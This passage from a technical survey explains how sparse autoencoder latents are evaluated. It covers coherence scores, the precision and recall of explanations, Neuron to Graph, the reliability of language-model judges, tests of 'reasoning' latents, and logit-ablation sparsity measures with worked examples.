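Density also distorts the new score, because any two images that activate a latent share at least that latent. If $k$ latents are active on each image, the index cannot be lower than $1/(2k-1)$, which is 0.053 for $k$ = 10 and 0.008 for $k$ = 64. Scores in these SAEs are often not much larger, and one BatchTopK SAE with $k$ = 32 had a mean of 0.084. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for TopK SAEs with $k$ = 10 than with larger $k$, and this minimum accounts for at least some of the difference.

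The score also relies on related features occurring together. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, every feature fires independently, so the other features on an input give no information about the one a latent represents. Even a perfect latent would score only about 0.03 on this data, barely above the floor. Conversely, redundant latents that always fire together would raise one another's scores. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for such cases by measuring how varied the activating images are.

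To test whether coherent latents are also more useful for editing, they trained a linear classifier on each SAE's latents, set the latents with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. When they set one latent to zero, the correlation between an SAE's mean Tversky score and the loss of accuracy was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. The Monosemanticity Score had a higher correlation with the loss for DINOv3 and BLIP2 and a lower one for CLIP.

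These correlations are high, but each is computed from 18 SAEs that differ in $k$. A small $k$ raises the minimum Tversky score and leaves fewer latents to carry the information about a class, so removing one does more damage. The score and the damage could therefore rise together even if coherence had no effect on editing. A comparison at fixed $k$ would rule out this explanation, but it would leave only six SAEs for each model.

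## Testing whether a simple explanation predicts a latent's activations

Density and kurtosis measure how often and how strongly a latent fires, but not what makes it fire. To find out, a person, a program or a language model writes a short explanation, such as "fires on the word 'stop'". Researchers use the explanation to predict where the latent will fire in new text, then compare the predictions with the actual activations. A poor match can mean that the latent has no simple trigger, or only that the explainer missed it.

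### Precision and recall of an explanation

Precision and recall are defined as they were for planted features, but the explanation is now the detector. Precision is the share of the activations it predicts that actually occur, and recall is the share of the latent's actual activations that it predicts.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case from 2023, when OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain single neurons. One unit fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted firing on every "stop" still got a high score. Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, including 60 times in "don't stop" and 40 times in "can't stop":

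| Explanation | Correct predictions | False predictions | Missed firings | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every "stop" | 100 | 900 | 0 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |
| "don't stop" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| "don't stop" or "can't stop" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The broad explanation predicts every real activation, but nine out of ten of its predictions are wrong. It could still score well under the 2023 method, known as simulation, because of how the researchers chose the test texts. In simulation, GPT-4 reads the explanation and predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Some of the texts activate the unit most strongly, and the rest are random. The strongly activating texts contain the full phrases, while most random texts don't contain "stop", so the 900 false predictions rarely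 occur in the test. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem is worse in larger SAEs, because their latents are rarer and more specific.

Measuring precision properly requires running the explanation on ordinary text until it has made enough predictions to check. Gao and colleagues considered this too expensive with GPT-4, so they used a cheaper program.

### Neuron to Graph

The program is an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G), which Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, introduced for the neurons of a six-layer language model. Its explanations are not sentences but short token patterns, some with wildcards. For each latent, the version for SAEs works as follows:

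1. It takes a random sample of up to 16 tokens on which the latent fires, each with the text before it.
2. It shortens each text from the left and keeps the shortest suffix on which the latent still has at least half of its original activation.
3. It replaces positions in this suffix with a padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.
4. It inserts a padding token at the beginning. If this changes whether the latent fires, the pattern depends on absolute position, and the explanation includes that condition.
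5. It merges the patterns into a tree, which it reads backwards from the token on which the latent fires.
6. It measures recall on another 16 randomly chosen activations, and precision on tokens that the patterns match.

Suppose a latent has an activation of 8 on the last word of "The children don't ever stop". GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t". If the activation is 1 for "stop" alone, 2 for "ever stop" and 6 for "'t ever stop", N2G keeps the last of these. Replacing "ever" with padding leaves an activation of 5, so the pattern becomes "'t", then any token, then "stop". This pattern also matches "won't just stop", which raises recall if the latent fires there and lowers precision if it does not.

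Foote and colleagues built their patterns from half of the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly and tested them on the other half. They also used a small language model to suggest substitutes for important tokens, and kept the substitutes that preserved half of the activation. They compared their method, N2G, with two lookup tables. One predicts that the neuron will fire on any token that activated it in the training texts, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

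| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token alone | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| N2G | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Token with five predecessors | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

N2G had the best average $F_1$ in every layer, but it did much worse on later layers, where neurons respond to more abstract concepts. Its precision would probably be even lower on ordinary text, where false matches are just as likely as in these strongly activating texts but neurons fire far less often.

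N2G matches exact tokens, so it cannot represent triggers such as "text in French" or "sarcasm". A low N2G score is therefore weak evidence against a latent. In examples from Gao and colleagues, the patterns for a latent that fires on words like "prank" had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For a latent that fires within dates and other strings of digits, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05, although a person might be able to describe its trigger. Scores for single latents are also imprecise. If the true recall is 50%, an estimate from 16 test activations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so averages over many latents are more informative.

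### Results for GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU SAEs with the same number of latents and a similar $L_0$. The N2G explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall and more than 0.9 times the precision of those of ReLU latents, so their $F_1$ was higher. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK latents fire less often on unrelated tokens.

Such firings would lower recall but not precision. Suppose a TopK latent and a ReLU latent both fire on the same 100 occurrences of a feature, and a pattern predicts 80 of them. If the ReLU latent also fires faintly on 60 unrelated tokens that fit no pattern, the pattern's recall for that latent falls from 80% to 80/160, or 50%. Its precision stays the same because the extra firings don't make any of its predictions wrong. This matches the direction of the published result. However, recall counts faint and strong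 firings equally, so the gap would probably be smaller if the test weighted firings by strength.

Latents were generally easier to explain in SAEs with more latents in total and fewer active per token. N2G also did better on earlier layers of GPT-2 small. Some of this reflects what N2G can express. It favours latents for particular words, and a wide SAE has room for many of them. Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's firings, could also raise the score. N2G could easily explain the latent for "short" in Gemma Scope, although that latent also carried part of the "starts with S" feature. N2G would need a long list of words with arbitrary gaps to explain the general "S" latent.

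The SAE with $n$ = 2,048 and $k$ = 512 is an exception to the trend, because its latents were easy to explain even though so many were active at once. Many of them fire on a large share of tokens, which makes them trivial to predict. An explanation that predicts firing on every token has a recall of 100% and a precision of $p$, the fraction of tokens on which the latent fires, so its $F_1$ is $2p/(1+p)$. This is 0.75 for a latent that fires on 60% of tokens and 0.002 for one that fires on 0.1%. An explanation score is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to this baseline.

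### Replacing activations with predicted ones

Precision and recall treat all firings alike and give every latent the same weight in the average. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed a stronger test, which replaces the latents' activations with values predicted from their explanations and then measures the downstream loss. This loss shows how well the model performs using only the part of the activations that the explanations cover.

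N2G stores a typical activation with each pattern, which gives a simulated value $s$ for every token. If $a$ is the actual activation, the experimenter multiplies $s$ by

$$c = \frac{E[sa]}{E[s^2]}$$

where $E$ is the average over a training set. This is the factor that minimizes the squared difference between $cs$ and $a$.

The scaling penalizes false predictions automatically. If the latent always fires with strength $A$ and the explanation predicts either 1 or 0, then $c$ equals $A$ times the precision. The share of the latent's total squared activation that the prediction accounts for is

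$$\frac{(E[sa])^2}{E[s^2]\,E[a^2]} = \text{precision} \times \text{recall}$$

The explanation "every 'stop'" has a precision of 10%, so the test would insert a tenth of the correct strength at each "stop". This explanation would account for only 10% of the squared activation, while "don't stop" would account for 60%.

On GPT-2 small, N2G explanations preserved more of the model's performance than a baseline that explained only pairs of adjacent tokens. Downstream loss was lower for wider SAEs and smaller $k$. The baseline is weak, since a model that knows only which token tends to follow a pair writes poor text. But this test favors dense latents less than binary precision and recall do, because predicting that a latent is active does not reproduce how its strength varies. Like any downstream loss, this one evaluates the whole dictionary rather than individual latents.

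### What a language-model judge has to decide

Explanations in plain language can describe topics and meanings that N2G cannot, but somebody has to apply them to new text. Researchers now usually ask a language model to do this. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced predictions of exact strength with yes-or-no tasks, arguing that whether a sparse latent fires accounts for most of its variance. Two of these tasks are now common:

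- **Detection.** The judge reads an explanation and a passage, and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in the passage. It does not have to identify the token.
- **Fuzzing.** The judge reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones the explanation describes.

An explanation that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the tokens are common. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both. If the explainer is given only the strongest activations, its explanation tends to be specific but miss many weaker activations, while a sample from all strengths can lead to an explanation that is too broad.

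Neither task would reliably catch the error in the "stop" explanation. In detection, random passages without the latent's trigger seldom contain "stop", so the judge would correctly reject them. In fuzzing, marks placed on random tokens seldom fall on "stop". To catch the error, the experimenter would have to add passages in which "stop" occurs but the latent does not activate.

Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples hides the same problem. Suppose a latent fires in one passage in 1,000, and a judge accepts all of these passages but also 1% of the others. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on positive and on negative examples, would be 99.5%. But on ordinary text, only about 9% of the passages the judge accepts would activate the latent.

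*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses detection. For each latent, the judge sees 14 sequences, of which ten are random, two activate the latent most strongly, and two are sampled with more weight on strong activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as the share of sequences the judge classifies correctly. If none of the ten random sequences activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71, so 0.71 is a better baseline for this benchmark than 0.5.

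*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), which studied TopK SAEs, uses a related test that needs no explanation. The judge sees five passages and has to find the one that does not activate the latent. That passage activates other latents, so the judge cannot pick it out just because it lacks distinctive content. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A good result shows that the activating passages have something in common, but it does not identify what they share.

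### How far to trust the judges' scores

An explanation score should depend mainly on the latent and its explanation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this on BatchTopK SAEs with $k$ = 160 for the language models Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent keeps its score, and values below 0.5 count as poor.

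| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Random choice of activating examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection scores were stable when the explanation was reworded, but not when a new random sample of examples was drawn from the same source. Fuzzing scores were unstable under both changes. For detection, the ten best-scoring latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A researcher who selects the "most interpretable" latents from a single run may therefore be selecting mostly on noise.

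The intraclass correlation can be low even when judging is accurate. If the latents in an SAE were all about equally explainable, there would be few stable differences between them, and even small errors would produce a low value. A ranking of the latents would still be useless in that case. Averages over a whole SAE were steadier, but differences between SAE architectures accounted for less of the variation than the choices in the table did. Karvonen and colleagues likewise note that automated scores often fail to distinguish architectures.

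Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that collects explanations of latents. Neuronpedia cuts most positive examples so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on negative examples were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880.

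The judges apparently did not use this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But an accuracy of 0.838 is not by itself evidence that the explanations are good, because a rule that ignores the explanations does better on the same examples.

As a more direct check, Chen also shuffled the explanations, so that the judge received another latent's explanation. On passages cut at random positions, the commercial model Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 from the correct explanations and 0.013 from the shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The explanations therefore contain information about the latents, though a correlation of 0.331 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Other baselines, such as SAEs trained on random networks, can also score well on explanations.

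### Inserting tokens to test "reasoning" latents

An explanation can predict activations well on the texts used to write it and still be wrong about what activates the latent. Labels such as "reasoning" are particularly at risk, because text containing step-by-step reasoning also often contains words such as "wait" and "therefore". A latent that activates on "wait" would distinguish reasoning text from other text without representing any reasoning.

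*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect SAEs to learn the words instead. The paper models reasoning text as one fixed direction for a recurring cue, plus variation spread over many other directions. The more directions share that variation, the smaller its component along each one. An L1 penalty sets these small components to zero and keeps the cue, and the paper derives a similar result for TopK. The model is highly simplified, so the paper uses it only to motivate an experiment.

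Researchers studied 22 combinations of language model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning text and general web text. They then found the tokens that activated each latent most strongly, inserted a few of them into web text, and measured the change in the latent's peak activation. In one version they inserted three tokens, and in others they inserted short phrases or included the words that usually came before a token.

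Between 45% and 90% of the candidates activated more strongly after the insertion, counting every statistically significant effect with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) of at least 0.2. An effect of 0.2 is small, and two normal distributions that far apart still overlap by 92%. Ma and colleagues also classified each latent by the insertion method that affected it most, which makes finding an effect more likely. In the 14 combinations detailed in the main text, 23 to 66 of the 100 candidates showed a large effect ($d$ of at least 0.8). For these latents, the inserted tokens are a much more convincing explanation than reasoning.

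Ma and colleagues tested latents that did not respond to the insertions by having a language model guess what triggered each one and write counterexamples. Texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning counted if they produced more than half of the latent's maximum activation on reasoning text. Paraphrases of strongly activating reasoning text counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Within the ten rounds allowed, the language model found counterexamples for all 248 latents tested, and the researchers classified none of these latents as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to set phrases such as "Let's break down".

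This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for those latents, but the test is strict. A judge with ten attempts might also find a few exceptions to a label that is mostly right. Running the same procedure on latents with uncontested labels, such as "French text", would show how often they pass. Ma and colleagues add that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which a search for single latents would miss.

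### Why an explainable latent may have no use

Even a correct explanation of what triggers a latent does not show that the latent affects the model's output. Precision, recall and the judges' scores depend only on the text and on the model's layers up to the point where the SAE reads the activations. If someone replaced all the later layers with random weights, the model would produce nonsense, but these scores would stay the same. The loss with predicted activations would change, because that test runs the later layers. But a latent with no effect on those layers' output could have a perfect explanation and make no difference to the loss.

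A latent can also have a clear effect on the output even when its trigger is hard to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because its explanation was little help in predicting which passages would activate it. A researcher who tested only for explainable triggers would have discarded this latent. Its role becomes visible when one changes its activation and reads what the model writes.

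## Measuring how many logits a latent affects by ablating it

Ablating a latent means removing its contribution to an activation and then running the rest of the model. The resulting change in the logits is the latent's effect on the output. Gao and colleagues scored SAEs by the share of logits that change when one latent is ablated. They treat a lower share as better because they expect real features to have narrow effects.

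This expectation comes from a hypothesis that Chris Olah and three colleagues published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary findings. In their view, a feature is a representation seen from the input and an action seen from the output, and both should be sparse. Because ordinary SAE training encourages only sparse activations, they suggested adding a penalty on each latent's activation multiplied by the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to that activation. This product estimates how much the latent affects the loss. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting latents seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but the researchers considered the trial inconclusive.

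The penalty and the ablation score test different versions of the hypothesis. The penalty is low if few latents affect a prediction, while the score is low if each latent affects few logits. An SAE in which a single latent moved every logit would have a low penalty but a high score.

### From an ablation to a score

For an SAE with decoder directions $d_j$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the procedure works as follows:

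1. The experimenter runs the model on a text, chooses a token, and records the logits at $T$ = 16 positions, starting no earlier than that token.
2. The experimenter sets the activation $z_j$ of one latent at the chosen token to zero, which removes $z_j d_j$ from the activation vector, and runs the remaining layers again.
3. Subtracting the old logits from the new ones gives $V$ differences at each position.
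4. At each position, the experimenter subtracts the median difference from all $V$ differences.
5. Joining the 16 lists gives one vector $\delta$ with $V \cdot T$ entries, whose score is

$$S = \frac{1}{V T} \left(\frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{V T} \cdot \frac{\left(\sum_i |\delta_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The experimenter then repeats this for the other latents and more tokens. Without the division by $VT$, the formula gives an effective number of affected logits, just as the squared ratio in Jacquier and colleagues' penalty gave an effective number of active latents.

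Suppose a vocabulary has five tokens, and an ablation changes their logits by 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 at a single position. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the shared change of 2 has no effect. Subtracting the median leaves (3, 1, 0, 0, 0). The absolute values sum to 4 and the squares to 10, so the effective number of affected logits is 4²/10 = 1.6, and $S$ = 1.6/5 = 0.32. Subtracting the mean of 2.8 instead would leave a non-zero value at every token, and $S$ would be 0.68.

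Experimenters also have to choose which activation to remove the latent from. They can subtract $z_j d_j$ from the model's original activation, which keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the SAE's reconstruction and compares it with the same reconstruction minus one latent. Both methods remove the same vector, but the later layers start from different activations, so the logit changes can differ. Comparing the reduced reconstruction with the original activation would be a mistake, because the result would include the effect of the reconstruction error.

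### What random changes would score

If $\delta$ has many independent entries from one distribution, $S$ approaches the squared mean absolute value divided by the mean square. For normally distributed changes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so

$$S = \frac{\sigma^2 \cdot 2/\pi}{\sigma^2} = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. If its scale is $b$, its mean absolute value is $b$ and its mean square is $2b^2$, so $S = b^2/(2b^2) = 1/2$. If an ablation changes a share $q$ of the logits by equal amounts and leaves the rest unchanged, $S$ equals $q$. If the changes within that share are normally distributed, $S$ is $0.64q$.

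Real ablations rarely leave a logit exactly unchanged, and many tiny changes can raise the score considerably. For example, if an ablation changes 50 of GPT-2's 50,257 logits at one position by 1 each and leaves the rest unchanged, $S$ is 0.1%. If the other logits change by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01, $S$ rises to 7%, and with a standard deviation of 0.015, it rises to 14%.

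Pooling the positions has the opposite effect. Suppose the logit changes at each position are normally distributed over the vocabulary, as for a random direction, but the changes at the 15 other positions are only 5% as large as those at the ablated token. The pooled score is then 12%, even though the effect at each position is spread over the whole vocabulary.

### Results for GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues applied the procedure to SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, whose latents scored 10–14%. For comparison, they ablated single channels of the residual stream (individual entries of the 768-entry activation vector). These scored about 60%, slightly below the value for random changes. Many individual effects also made sense. For example, one latent active inside quotation marks raised the logits of tokens that close the quotation.

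The latents' effects are much sparser than the channels', but they are not sparse in absolute terms. A score of 10% corresponds to about 5,000 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary at each of the 16 positions, and 14% to about 7,000. A latent that only promoted closing quotation marks would affect a few dozen. Each latent may still have a few clear targets, because a few large changes combined with many small ones could produce the same score.

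If the logit changes at each position are roughly normally distributed, the channels could score 60% only if their effects were almost equally strong at all 16 positions. The latents could therefore have scored lower either because they affected fewer tokens' logits or because their effects faded faster after the ablated token. Separate scores for each position would show which.

Ablation effects became sparser as $k$ increased, until the trend reversed at $k$ = 512, where the SAEs had many dense latents. The reversal fits the hypothesis, since those latents also seemed less interpretable. But it may be exaggerated if the average is taken over ablations at randomly chosen tokens, because a latent that fires on 40% of tokens would then count 400 times as often as one that fires on 0.1%.

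The improvement at smaller $k$ is harder to explain. When $k$ is too small, a latent may mix several features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in synthetic data, and so affect the logits of all of them. The ablations may also become weaker as $k$ grows, which can make their effects sparser even when the latents are no better. The activation vectors have length one, so if the active latents were perpendicular and equally strong, each would have an activation of $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.18 for $k$ = 32 and 0.06 for $k$ = 256.

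SAEs with more latents generally had sparser effects too, as did SAEs on later layers.

### Do sparse effects indicate a real feature?

The argument for the score resembles the one for kurtosis. If two features each change a different 5% of the logits by equal amounts, a latent that mixes them equally changes 10%. A direction that mixes thousands of features should change nearly all logits, by amounts that are roughly normally distributed, and score about 64%. A latent with a much lower score is therefore unlikely to be an arbitrary direction, provided that the model's features have sparse effects.

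However, an effect can have a low score even if it is too small to matter, because multiplying every logit change by a millionth leaves $S$ the same. Rounding can even make a negligible effect look sparse. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 32 and 64 are 0.25 apart. If an ablation should change logits in this range by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 3% of them would cross a rounding boundary and appear to change by 0.25, while the rest would appear unchanged. The score would be 3% instead of 64%.

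Removing a latent often has only a weak effect on logits. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed latents associated with a single word and measured how far that word's logit fell. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the fall was significantly larger than for control latents of similar strength, but most of the effects were small. Among latents for ordinary nouns, which made up half of the sample, only 13% changed the word's logit by more than 0.1 (enough to change its odds by about 10%), compared with 58% among latents for numbers.

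The length of the removed vector is a poor measure of the ablation's effect. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked most relevant hardly changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although the removed vector was only a quarter as long.

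Experimenters can deal with this problem by reporting the size of an effect along with its sparsity and comparing the effect with a control. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic set latents to zero or doubled them, and compared the rise in the model's loss with the rise after other changes of similar size. The latents clearly had more influence than random directions, though he described the results as preliminary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses a stricter control. It pairs each latent that seems to promote related words with one that does not. Both latents fire at the same position in the same text, and their decoder vectors differ in length by at most 5%.

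A high score is also weak evidence against a latent. A feature for French text should lower the logits of most English words, which make up much of GPT-2's vocabulary. Other features may mainly influence how later layers process the text, and so affect many logits indirectly. Cho and colleagues found that removing latents from early layers mostly disrupted the layers that followed, while removing them from late layers changed the output more directly. With BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, removing latents lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.006 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.182 in the last. Gao and colleagues' better scores for later layers may therefore partly reflect how close those layers are to the output, so a fair comparison of SAEs should use the same layer.

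A latent can also have sparse effects simply because its direction is close to the vector the model uses to compute one token's logit. If someone copied such a vector into an SAE's dictionary, ablating that latent would affect that token's logit most, even if the model did not use the direction at that layer. The many small changes to other logits give some protection against this, because they raise $S$. If the tokens' output vectors were random directions in 768 dimensions, removing one of them would change its own token's logit 28 times as much as a typical other logit, yet $S$ would still be 63%. In real models, related words have similar output vectors, so a direction shared by many related words could have a much lower score.

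This objection applies even more strongly to Cho and colleagues' study of single-word latents, because they measured only the word's own logit. They had selected latents whose direction resembled the word's input vector, which GPT-2 and Gemma also use as its output vector. But when they compared these latents with controls equally close to a word's vector, the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests.

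### Sparse in one context or consistent across contexts

Hoang and colleagues tested whether removing a latent has a similar effect in different texts. They used ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents each, all for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they examined whether the vectors of logit changes from many texts pointed in one direction, lay in a low-dimensional space or were scattered.

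They distinguished two roles a latent can have. A value-like latent carries fixed information, such as which country a city belongs to. A pointer-like latent supports an operation whose result depends on the text. In one task, a sequence of random words appeared twice, and the model had to repeat the word that had followed the sequence the first time. A latent that helps with this should promote a different word in every text.

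Few latents of either kind had effects in a single direction. The effects of value-like latents more often lay in a low-dimensional space, usually with several dimensions, while those of pointer-like latents were mostly scattered. The comparison is uneven because the TopK SAE had 1,167 value-like latents with enough active texts but at most 22 pointer-like latents for any one task.

A latent's effects can vary from text to text and still be sparse. A perfect copying latent could raise only one logit in each text, but a different one each time. It would have the lowest possible ablation score, even though its effects would have no common direction. A latent for French, by contrast, could change thousands of logits in the same way every time. The results are therefore stronger evidence against relying on a latent to control a particular output than against the hypothesis that latents have sparse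 effects.

### Compensation by later layers

Removing one part of a language model often changes what other parts do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer and found that another attention layer made up for some of the loss. They also found that late MLP modules tend to lower the logit of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation on ordinary text after removing single attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. The compensation was imperfect and varied between heads.

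Compensation by later layers can raise or lower the ablation score. Suppose that removing a latent would lower five logits by (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) if the later layers did not compensate, for a score of 0.32. If they undo two thirds of the largest change, the logits fall by (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the score is 0.40. If they undo all of it, the logits fall by (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the score is 0.20, and the measurement misses the latent's main effect.

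Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed part before the ablation. They studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, a task in which one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Each true statement had a false partner, so the researchers could vary the signal in these core neurons between its value for the original statement and its value for the partner. They describe the strength of the signal by a number $\lambda$, which is +1 for the original value, 0 halfway and −1 for the partner's value. The contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$ to the answer followed a straight line:

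$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when $\lambda$ is 0, and $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the unit responds to the core neurons. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the core neurons more when their signal is stronger. Weakening the signal then weakens the opposition, which looks like a repair.

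Of 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths, with an $R^2$ of 0.65–0.91 depending on the model. A unit that only switched on after damage would not produce such a line. In another task, seven of the ten attention heads tested in GPT-2 small followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. None of these experiments involved SAE latents. The researchers also chose the 81 units because their weights affect words for truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

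If other parts of the model counteract latents too, ablating a latent removes both its own contribution and the opposition to it, so the measured effect is the contribution minus the opposition. This correctly measures how the model would behave without the latent, but it can understate what the latent contributes while it is present.

### Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and steering

Mean-ablation replaces a latent's activation with its average instead of zero. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent is active. The table uses Ahmad and colleagues' scale to compare the strength of these interventions on an invented neuron, whose activation is 6 on one text, 2 on its partner and 1 on average, and on an invented latent, whose activation is 6 on 0.1% of tokens and 0 on the rest.

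| Intervention | Neuron's value | Neuron's $\lambda$ | Latent's value | Latent's $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
| Partner's value | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean-ablation | 1 | −1.5 | 0.006 | −1 |
| Zero-ablation | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Doubling | 12 | +4 | 12 | +3 |

Zero-ablating the neuron changes its activation by much more than the difference between the two texts. For a sparse latent, zero is the normal value when the feature is absent, and mean-ablation is almost the same as zero-ablation. The choice between them matters more for dense latents, whose average can be far from zero. Doubling and strong steering take both units outside the range between the two texts, and Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight-line law holds only within this range.

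The strength of an edit can also change the sparsity score. Very small edits change the logits in proportion to their strength, so $S$ stays constant, but larger edits also have effects that are not proportional. If an edit of strength $s$ changes five logits by $(s, 0.2s^2, 0, 0, 0)$, the score is close to 0.20 for small $s$, 0.28 for $s$ = 1 and 0.40 for $s$ = 5. Guo and colleagues found that gradients, which describe only very small edits, correctly predicted whether ablating a single latent would raise or lower the answer's probability in 91–97% of cases with an effect. This suggests that many ablations are mild enough for the proportional approximation to predict the direction of the effect, although the result does not test how well it predicts the pattern of changes over the whole vocabulary.

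Comparisons between SAEs, or between latents and channels, should therefore use interventions of equal strength, but strength can be measured in different ways. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) transferred the values of a group of latents from one sentence to another to make the model prefer "are" over "is", or the reverse. They calculated the values once with the SAE's encoder and once with a separate optimization. They then rescaled the second edit to match the first, either in length or in how much it changed the next-token probabilities, as measured by the KL divergence.

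On 304 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of the two edits differed by an average of 0.181 logits when the edits had equal length, and by 0.021 when they had equal KL divergence. With equal length, the second edit failed to change the model's preference in 11 of the 175 cases where the first had succeeded, but with equal KL divergence it succeeded in all of them. In 24 sentences about "himself" and "herself", however, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest agreement. The researchers treat matching the KL divergence as a diagnostic because it uses the outputs under study.

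Ablation and steering can also give opposite results for the same latent. Bal's silent latents, for example, worked for steering but had no effect when ablated, so their $S$ would be zero divided by zero. They were rare in the best SAE, but in a poorly trained one, up to 77% of the features with a matching direction had such a latent. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the latent's current contribution, while steering tests what its direction can do, which may include effects that never occur in normal use.

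### Measuring whether the right logits change

The ablation score does not depend on which logits change. If the changes are (3, 1, 0, 0, 0), the score is 0.32 whether the latent should affect the first token, the second or the fifth. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses ablation precision, which is the intended effect on the logits divided by the unintended effect. If each effect is measured as a sum of absolute changes, the precision in this example is 3 when the first token is the target, 1/3 when it is the second and 0 when it is the fifth.

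The paper compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose encoder selects latents by cosine similarity, so the length of the activation vector does not matter. For each class of text, the experiment removes the latents that are most useful to a classifier for recognizing that class. When 500 latents were removed, the intended effects were similar, but the ordinary SAE caused much more collateral change, and its precision fell towards 1. The ablation score could not have separated the intended change from the collateral change.

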